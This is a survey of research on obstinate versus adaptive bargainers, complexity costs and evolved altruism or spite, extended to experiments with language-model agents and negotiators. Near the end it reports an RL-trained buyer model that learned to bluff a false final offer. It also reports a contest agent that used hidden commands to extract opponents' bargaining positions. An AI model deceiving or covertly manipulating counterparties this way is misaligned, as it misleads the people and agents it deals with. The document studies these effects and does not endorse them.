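In the models with obstinate and adaptive agents, greedy demands survive because enough opponents give in to them, and they cause the most waste when two of them meet. In the ultimatum game, the two sides have separate roles. Poulsen's earlier result shows that toughness dies out in that game unless the proposer sees it. This implies little lasting waste, because responders seldom refuse offers when proposers can see their commitment.

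In the two-stage demand game, by contrast, Poulsen finds that waste can arise under any procedure that sometimes assigns two players the same role. Clear roles might therefore prevent some failed deals without making anyone less greedy. If by custom the seller names a price and the buyer takes it or leaves it, two sellers never make fixed demands of each other, though the buyer may still get a very poor deal.

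## When flexible reasoning costs more than a fixed rule

Ellingsen's adaptive agents read their opponents without effort, but in practice this takes time and attention, which an agent who always makes the same demand doesn't need. If the two types otherwise earn the same, even a tiny difference in effort gives the agent with the fixed demand an advantage.

Suppose everyone in the demand game is adaptive and splits the pie equally. If each agent uses up a thousandth of the pie reading its opponent, it ends up with 0.499. A newcomer who demands half from everyone gets 0.5 and spreads. The same can happen in any population of adaptive agents who all behave alike, because a newcomer can follow their common behaviour as a fixed rule without reading its opponents.

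In Ellingsen's model, chance can erode the majority who insist on half. A cost of adapting gives those who insist on half a small lead over adaptive agents, which makes the equal split more secure. Adaptive agents regain the advantage only if there are enough greedy agents to give way to. If adapting costs 0.001 and greedy agents demand 0.6, greedy agents must make up more than 0.25% of the population.

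### Waiting for the other side to give in

Abreu and Sethi study this cost in a longer negotiation, in which nobody can see whether an opponent is obstinate. They build on the game in Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), where adaptive agents imitate obstinate ones, hoping that opponents will take their demands as final. If two demands add up to more than the pie, each side waits for the other to concede, and the longer an opponent holds out, the more likely it is to be truly obstinate.

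Suppose both sides demand 0.6 of the pie, and each day of delay lowers the value of a deal by 1%. An agent who concedes gets 0.4, so waiting another day loses 0.004. If the opponent concedes that day, the agent gains an extra 0.2, so an adaptive agent will wait only if the chance of this is at least 2%. In equilibrium the chance is exactly 2%, and adaptive agents get 0.4 on average, the same as if they had conceded at once. If 5% of agents are obstinate, the last adaptive agents concede after about 150 days. If both sides demand 0.8 instead, the wait can last about 900 days and adaptive agents get only 0.2 on average.

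Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) explain in *Reputational Bargaining* that a smaller demand makes a bargainer stronger because it leaves the opponent with more to lose by waiting. If one side demands 0.6 of the pie and the other 0.7, and each has a 5% chance of being obstinate, their formulas imply that the greedier side concedes immediately 53% of the time. An adaptive agent earns about 0.46 with the smaller demand and 0.40 with the larger one. Abreu and Gul found that two equally patient bargainers split the pie about equally when obstinate agents are very rare but make a wide enough range of demands.

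### Why some agents must be obstinate

Abreu and Gul assume that some agents are obstinate. Abreu and Sethi instead ask which types selection would keep if adaptive agents' payoffs were reduced to reflect their more sophisticated behaviour. They prove that a stable population must include obstinate agents, however small the reduction.

A simple illustration, which is much narrower than their model, shows what balances the two types. Suppose all obstinate agents demand the same share x, which is more than half, and all adaptive agents imitate them. An adaptive agent earns 1 − x on average, before the cost of adapting. An obstinate agent does slightly worse, because it never reaches a deal with another obstinate agent, whereas an adaptive agent eventually settles for 1 − x. If h is the obstinate share of the population, the formulas for the waiting game imply that the difference is

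(1 − x)·h^(x/(1 − x)).

When 5% of agents are obstinate and demand 0.6, this is only about 0.0045. If adapting costs more than that, the obstinate agents spread. As they become more common, they meet each other more often, until the difference equals the cost, k. Their share is then

h = (k/(1 − x))^((1 − x)/x).

With costs measured as shares of the pie, this gives:

| Obstinate demand | Obstinate share if k = 0.001 | Obstinate share if k = 0.01 | Everyone's payoff if k = 0.001 |
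|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8% | 8.5% | 0.399 |
| 0.8 | 27% | 47% | 0.199 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 77% | 0.099 |

The share of obstinate agents falls slowly as the cost of flexible reasoning shrinks. With a demand of 0.8, a cost of one millionth of the pie still leaves nearly 5% of agents obstinate.

None of these mixtures would last if agents with other fixed demands could enter. In the first row, a newcomer who always asks for 0.4 gets it from everyone without delay and has no cost of adapting, and so earns more than the incumbents' 0.399. A newcomer who insists on half might do even better, if opponents take the unusual demand as a sign of obstinacy and give way at once. Abreu and Sethi allow for such competition and find that stability limits which fixed demands can coexist. These limits are tied to the share of agents making each demand and the share who remain adaptive.

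In the 2001 version of their paper, Abreu and Sethi report that stable populations range from those that agree immediately to those that lose the whole surplus. The share of obstinate agents is largest when the loss is either negligible or almost complete, probably because adapting gains an agent little in either case. If nearly all demands are compatible, a fixed rule works about as well, and if nearly all the surplus is lost, being able to concede gains very little. Adapting is worth more between these extremes, where a timely concession can still save a good part of the surplus.

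Friedman and Singh point out that Abreu and Sethi's long-run test is essentially the same as their own. All surviving types must earn the same, and no other type could earn more. Only two populations pass this test in Friedman and Singh's trust game, but a continuum of populations passes it in Abreu and Sethi's bargaining game. The theory is therefore much better at explaining why obstinate bargainers exist than at predicting how much they will demand.

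Abreu and Gul's more definite prediction depends on their assumption that each stubborn agent has a fixed demand and no choice about it. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) lets people who can't back down choose their opening demands. An example is a political leader who knows that retreating would bring punishment at home. When such people are rare, adaptive agents can end up with any feasible payoff, and delays can be of any length. A demand that would normally be unattractive can be worthwhile if opponents believe that mostly stubborn people make it.

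### Fixed actions in the effort game

In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton (2022) study how a cost of adapting affects altruism and spite. They return to the effort game, in which adaptive agents see how much weight an opponent puts on the other player's payoff and choose the best response. They add agents who put in the same effort against everyone, and whose opponents know that effort in advance.

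With k = 1 and b = −1, where k is again the return on effort, the stable weight was −1/3, and a spiteful agent gained because self-interested opponents reduced their effort. An agent with a fixed effort of 1/3 does not reduce it. Against this agent, the spiteful agent chooses an effort of 0.389 and earns 0.108, less than the 0.111 that two agents with a fixed effort of 1/3 earn from each other. A population with this fixed effort can therefore keep spiteful newcomers out.

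DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, once fixed efforts are possible, two kinds of population can last:

- one in which everyone has the fixed effort that self-interested players would choose in equilibrium;
- one in which everyone is adaptive and has a weight that was already stable among adaptive agents.

Neither the spiteful population nor the population with a fixed effort of 1/3 is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, because some newcomers earn exactly as much as the incumbents. In the spiteful population, agents with a fixed effort of 3/8 match the incumbents' effort and earnings, so they can become common by chance. Once they make up about half of the population, a self-interested adaptive newcomer can enter, because the fixed-effort agents don't raise their effort against it. In the population with a fixed effort of 1/3, self-interested adaptive agents earn as much as the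 incumbents, and if they replace most of them by chance, spite can spread again.

These ties break if adaptive agents lose any payoff at all by adapting. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that only the population with the fixed self-interested effort then survives, and that it becomes evolutionarily stable. In the spiteful population, agents with a fixed effort of 3/8 earn slightly more than the incumbents and spread. But once most agents have a fixed effort, few back down when they face a high one. Agents with lower fixed efforts then do better, and 1/3 is the only effort that resists all others.

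Selection thus removes spite, altruism and adaptive reasoning together. This raises everyone's payoff from 0.094 to 0.111 when b is −1, but lowers it from 0.469 to 0.444 when b is 1/2, where altruism would have evolved.

The penalty for flexible reasoning does more damage in this model than in Abreu and Sethi's bargaining game because the games differ. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume a single equilibrium, so a population can settle on one effort that is already everyone's best reply, and flexible agents then have nothing to adapt to. In bargaining, obstinate agents with incompatible demands can fail to agree, so an agent gains from being able to concede.

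Flexible reasoning can also lower a type's payoff enough to make it rarer without eliminating it. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) models a population in which people who follow conditional rules can coexist with unconditional defectors. Deducting a small amount from the rule-followers' payoffs lowers their stable share of the population. The formula also implies that they need a larger initial share to survive, and that they can't coexist with defectors at all if the deduction is too large.

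### One preference or many fixed rules

People face more than one kind of interaction, and a fixed rule that suits one may do badly in another. Suppose agents play the effort game with b = 1/2 half of the time and with b = −1/2 the rest of the time. The self-interested equilibrium effort is 0.667 in the first game and 0.4 in the second. An agent that chose an effort of 0.533 in both games, against opponents that chose the equilibrium effort each time, would lose about 0.018 per game. It would do better to learn two efforts and recognise when to use each.

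DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, for each number that an agent's strategy stores. An agent with fixed efforts stores one number for every different effort it uses. An adaptive agent stores only the weight it puts on others' payoffs, but it also incurs the penalty for adapting. In one set of simulations, the penalty is 0.001 for each stored number and 0.00001 for adapting. An agent with two fixed efforts then loses 0.002, while an adaptive agent loses 0.00101. With ten games that each need a different effort, an agent with fixed efforts would lose 0.01, and the adaptive agent would still lose 0.00101.

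Each simulation had ten agents and ran for thirty rounds. In every round, an agent usually switched to the strategy that did best, after costs, against a randomly chosen opponent, and occasionally to a random one. DiGiovanni and colleagues say that this process fits learning during a lifetime better than genetic inheritance. They set the cost per stored number at roughly the lowest level that made adaptive agents win almost every time. The simulations therefore show what evolves when this cost is high enough, but not how often it would be that high.

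In the first set, agents spent half their time in a game where they barely affected each other (b = 0.001). In the other game, b ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. Spite evolved when b was strongly negative, and altruism evolved when it was strongly positive. Between −0.1 and 0.1, the evolved weight was close to zero. At −0.01, the population ended up with a single fixed effort, because the two games were so similar that the same effort worked in both.

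A second set, with a penalty of 0.002 per stored number, varied how often agents played each game. When b was −1/2 and 1/2 equally often, the population became altruistic, probably because agents put in more effort and earn more when b is positive, which gives the positive game more influence on which weight does best. When b was −0.75 in one game and 0.05 in the other, spite evolved even if the negative game was fairly rare, and it was about equally strong whenever that game made up more than about a tenth of play. A preference can therefore come mostly from a minority of interactions in which people affect each other strongly, and carry over to the rest.

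When one of the games made up only 0.005% of play, the population again settled on one fixed effort. Adapting to such a rare game brought too little benefit to outweigh even the very small penalty for adapting.

DiGiovanni and colleagues varied the cost per stored number from 0 to 0.002, with b at −1/2 and 1/2. Without this cost, agents usually ended up with the self-interested effort in each game. At intermediate costs, populations often alternated between self-interested adaptive agents and agents with fixed efforts. At a cost of 0.0015, adaptive agents won in every mix of games tested, and total payoffs were at their highest when the negative game made up 70% of play or less, though at 70% the evolved weight was only 0.0004 and payoffs hardly changed. When the negative game made up 90%, spite evolved and total payoffs were close to their lowest.

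A cost of 0.0015 is about 0.5% of what self-interested players earn on average when the two games are equally common, which doesn't seem excessive for learning a separate rule. But it is 150 times the cost of adapting. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio might look unrealistic, but argue that the ability to reason is a one-time investment that may matter only as a tiebreaker, whereas people have to learn each special rule and recognise when it applies. This argument is more convincing for someone who constantly meets new situations than for someone who makes the same few deals every week.

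### The price of a secret handshake

Complexity costs also weaken the argument that visible preferences lead to efficient outcomes. That argument requires newcomers to act one way toward incumbents and another way toward each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that this flexibility has a higher complexity cost than a fixed action or an ordinary preference.

In the population with a fixed effort of 1/3, two newcomers who each put in 1/4 earn 0.125 instead of 0.111. If the handshake lowers their payoff by 0.001, they earn less than the incumbents until they make up about 7% of the population. An inefficient outcome can therefore survive if newcomers arrive in small enough numbers. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove this for a single game and conjecture that it holds across many games.

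Elaborate punishment strategies may be vulnerable to simpler ones for the same reason. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1992 that people can make almost any behaviour stable by punishing both offenders and anyone who fails to punish offenders. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that such a strategy has to recognise what counts as an offence and as a punishment in every game. If obeying it is only slightly better than being punished, a newcomer with a simpler strategy could accept the punishment and still do better overall. Herold and Kuzmics's hostile types might face a similar problem, since they have to tell their own kind from everyone else.

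### What the cost is for

Abreu and Sethi penalise sophistication in one kind of negotiation, which favours fixed demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues apply the same penalty within a single game, where it also tends to favour fixed demands. Their separate penalty for each number an agent stores can favour adaptive agents instead, because an adaptive agent can store one preference and use it in many games.

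The results depend on how complexity is measured. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe earlier work on repeated games that treats a strategy as a simple machine, whose states determine what the player does next. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1986 version, a machine with fewer states is favored only when two machines earn the same. When Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram also counted the possible moves between states, the only stable outcomes were equilibria of the game played once.

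How an agent stores its rule also matters in bargaining. A bargainer who wants half the pie and stores that demand as an amount has to change it from 50 to 150 when the pie grows from 100 to 300, but a demand stored as a share can stay the same. If DiGiovanni and colleagues' measure counted demands as shares, insisting on half in a hundred different deals would count as simpler than having a preference and adapting it to each deal. A bargainer who could get two thirds from some partners but only a third from others would need at least two fixed demands, and a single preference might then be simpler. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that, besides altruism and spite, an aversion to exploitation or inequality might also be simple and general enough to evolve.

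## Selection among learning agents and automated negotiators

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a test of whether a change is an improvement, and selection can act on that test. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compared learners that care only about their own payoff with learners that want a high total payoff and a small gap between the two players' payoffs. The learners that cared about the total and the gap displaced the selfish ones in most of the games studied, as long as learning had enough time to work.

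### Selfish and fairness-minded learners

In one of these games, each player can give up 1 in every round to give the other 2. Two players who always cooperate earn 1 each per round, and two who never do earn nothing. A strategy is a player's chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each learner regularly considers a slightly different strategy and works out how it would do against the opponent's current strategy.

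A selfish learner adopts a new strategy if it raises its own payoff. A fairness-minded learner mostly adopts changes that narrow the gap when the two payoffs are far apart, and changes that raise the total when they are close. When it is behind, it will therefore accept a loss of 1 if the other player loses 2, much as a vengeful responder does when refusing a small offer.

McAvoy and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations from random starting strategies. Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating, with the great majority defecting on each other. When one learner was fairness-minded, most pairs ended up cooperating.

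Suppose both players start by defecting. Their payoffs are equal, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate now and then. This lowers its own payoff at first. But once its chance of cooperating is more than 50 percentage points higher after the opponent cooperates than after the opponent defects, a selfish opponent earns more by cooperating, because giving up 1 now returns more than 1 in the next round. The selfish learner never sees what the other is trying to maximise and adapts only to how it plays, which is how Heifetz and colleagues expected commitment to work between players who interact for long enough.

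McAvoy and colleagues then let the two learning rules compete in a large population under payoff-monotone dynamics. The result depends on how many chances players have to revise their strategies before selection compares them:

- With fewer than about 20, selfish learning wins, because opponents haven't yet responded to the fairness-minded learner's generosity.
- With slightly more, either rule can keep the other out once it is common.
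- From about 60, fairness-minded learning takes over, even from a starting share of 0.1%.

Selfish learning can survive in games where selfish pairs earn the highest possible total but share it unequally. Each learner is as likely to get the larger share as the smaller one, so selfish learners earn as much on average as they would from fair sharing.

A dislike of inequality isn't enough by itself. Learners whose only objective was fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs against selfish ones. Those whose only objective was the total payoff cooperated unconditionally, and selfish opponents exploited them. Learners that combined fairness with their own payoff did about as badly as two selfish learners. The successful rule also requires information about both players' payoffs, which a bargainer often doesn't have.

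McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. Some faced a generous program and others an extortionate one, which always kept the larger share of the gains. People would have earned the most against either program by cooperating in every round. Their cooperation rate started at about 31% and rose by the end to 85% against the generous program, but only 33% against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer, just as rejections in the ultimatum game depend on whether a person chose the offer. This fits fairness-minded learning but doesn't show that selection produced it.

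### Selecting strategies and instructions for language models

For agents based on language models, selection can act on a written strategy or instruction. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had populations of 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives some of its resources to another, which receives twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. Donors saw what the recipient had last given and some of what earlier partners had given, but not the recipient's strategy. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors'. The experiment ran for ten generations and was run five times for each of three models.

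Average resources grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they fell slightly with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of the five runs. In those runs, the first generation gave away at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

One Claude strategy from the tenth generation shows how firm these agents were. Leaving aside small adjustments, an agent using it would give 79% of its resources to a recipient if that recipient and the earlier partners had all given 60%. The agent never refused outright, and would still give 25% to a recipient who had given nothing.

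In another version, agents could punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters, and their average resources fell substantially. Survival depended on rank, which can favour spite, but in a population of 12 an agent has to destroy more than 11 times what it spends to gain on the others' average. Punishing could still help an agent overtake a close rival for the last surviving place. The fall in resources shows that punishment harmed the population, but it doesn't show that punishers were more likely to survive.

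Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that selection may not explain all of the change. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how to check for this. Their 20 agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems rather than bargaining. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones with rewritten copies of profitable agents' instructions. Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% on average in ten runs where mistakes reduced an agent's earnings. In ten control runs, where removal and copying were random, it still rose from 38% to 67%. The control group's rise wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting alone could account for up to half of the improvement.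 Vallinder and Hughes had no such control, so it is hard to know how much of the generosity in their experiment came from selection.

### Small groups and large ones

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to selecting a disposition in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either selfish or collective. The models had written strategies for each instruction beforehand. After a few games, each user compared payoffs with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy the other user's model and instruction if that user had earned more. Selection was fairly weak, since users copied someone with equal earnings half of the time, and the largest possible difference in earnings raised this only to 73%.

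The agents played three games for 20 rounds each. In the first, contributions to a public good double in value, and the whole group shares them equally. In the second, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. In the third, players share a resource that runs out if they take too much. These are the averages at the end of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs for each game and group size. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible total payoff and 100% at the highest:

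| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Contribution threshold | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of collective agents by chance, and these groups do well. Willis and colleagues think this is why the collective instruction survives better in small groups.

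Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't recognise or single out a selfish agent. The results for large groups therefore agree with the theory that selection favours self-interest when preferences are hidden. They aren't evidence about spite, because the selfish instruction was to put one's own welfare first, not to harm others.

Cooperation does better when agents meet in pairs. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. In one set of strategies, cooperative agents always cooperated with each other but only 37% of the time with aggressive ones. A follow-up with newer models, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), found that a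 bias towards cooperation persisted under selection in populations of 12. The follow-up leaves open whether population size or the method of selection explains the contrast with populations of hundreds. The games also differ, because an agent in a pair can withhold cooperation from just the one who defected, whereas in a large group this also hurts everyone else.

The rules of the game can matter as much as its size. *CoopEval* (2026) gave language models mechanisms that support cooperation, such as contracts. As the population shifted towards better-performing agents, 90% to 100% of outcomes became cooperative. When the models explained their decisions, they almost never mentioned competitiveness or a dislike of inequality. Their explanations show no sign of spite, though stated reasons are weak evidence of what drives a model.

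*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) let agents read the programs their opponents would use. It started with equal numbers of cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximising agents, all based on the model Kimi-K2, and calculated which would spread under a similar process. In one game, the payoff maximisers took over from almost any starting mix, even though the cooperative agents could read their opponents' programs.

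Punishment has spread in at least one simulated society. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents shared restaurant bills over ten rounds and imitated each other's strategies. Some strategies punished both defectors and agents who failed to punish. Harsher punishment led the population to adopt cooperative strategies, two of which earned the same, so agents kept switching between them. The models carried out their assigned strategies almost perfectly, so the result is mainly evidence about the strategies rather than the models' own dispositions.

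### Training a negotiator on its own gains

Training a single negotiator resembles selection, because behaviour that earns more becomes more common. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer. Its reward was the share of the available gain it captured, or zero if the deal failed. The seller was another copy of the model and didn't learn.

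The buyer went through four phases in 60 rounds of training. It first learned to open with very low offers. Between rounds 12 and 20 these became so low that sellers often walked away, and the reward stopped rising. The buyer then made more moderate offers. In the final phase it lowered its offers again while getting better at persuasion, and about 90% of possible deals succeeded.

In one test, the buyer could spend up to $56 on a product listed at $70. The untrained model opened at $50 and went up to $56 on its second turn. The trained model opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and told the seller, "I can go no higher," and the seller accepted. The trained model could have paid another $26, so it had learned to fake a commitment.

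In four negotiations over each of 128 new products, the trained buyer got an average of 77% of the available gain, compared with 1% before training and 40% for GPT-5.4. Against a seller told to be unyielding, the trained buyer got only 12% and GPT-5.4 got nothing. An unyielding seller limits what buyers gain, but it isn't clear from these figures whether the seller earned more or just lost sales.

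In a Microsoft Research study, *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters in six kinds of negotiation and found a similar shift towards tougher opening offers. As a buyer, the model opened below its target price 78% of the time after training, up from 3% before. Its score rose from 0.17 to 0.84 in one price negotiation and from 0.32 to 0.58 in another, but only from 0.48 to 0.50 when two campers divided food, water and firewood. This suggests that training helps most where one side's gain is the other's loss. However, for the two price negotiations, the model was first trained on examples of bargaining, which may explain part of the difference.

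Both studies measured success by the agent's own gain, so neither rewarded an agent for making the other side do worse. They also do not show what would happen if all negotiators became equally tough, which is when toughness does the most damage in the theoretical models.

Training can also produce agents that are firm without being greedy. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) studied agents based on Qwen-2.5-7B and trained with Advantage Alignment. Across eight training runs, they cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, but defected against agents that always defected. The study compared their average rewards against different opponents, but didn't let the types compete for a share of a population.

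### Contests between negotiating styles

Contests compare negotiators but don't make more copies of the winners. ANAC's *Tournament 19190 Results*, for example, ranks 40 programs by their mean score in 25,600 automated negotiations. The winner averaged 5,154 and the runner-up 5,092. The ranking doesn't classify the programs as tough or accommodating.

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, compared negotiating styles using instructions that 253 people wrote for AI agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations altogether. GPT-4.5 rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

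Warm agents reached deals more often than other agents but gained less from the deals they reached, while dominant agents gained more. When failed deals are included, warm agents earned more points in the rental and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions. These results are correlations, and the agents' instructions differed in many other ways, so warmth may not have caused all of the difference.

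The contest's ranking also counted how opponents felt about the negotiation. The agent that claimed the most value used hidden commands to make opponents reveal their bargaining positions, but it was among the bottom 4% in opponents' ratings and didn't win. The winner planned each negotiation in detail, kept its plans from opponents and reached a deal 81% of the time. It did better than 93% of agents at claiming value and better than 97% in opponents' ratings.

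Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a later version of the study, with over 180,000 negotiations, in which aggressive agents were more likely to end without a deal. The first version found no significant effect of dominance on the chance of a deal. The two findings are compatible if coldness rather than assertiveness drives opponents away. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may stay at the table however badly the other behaves.
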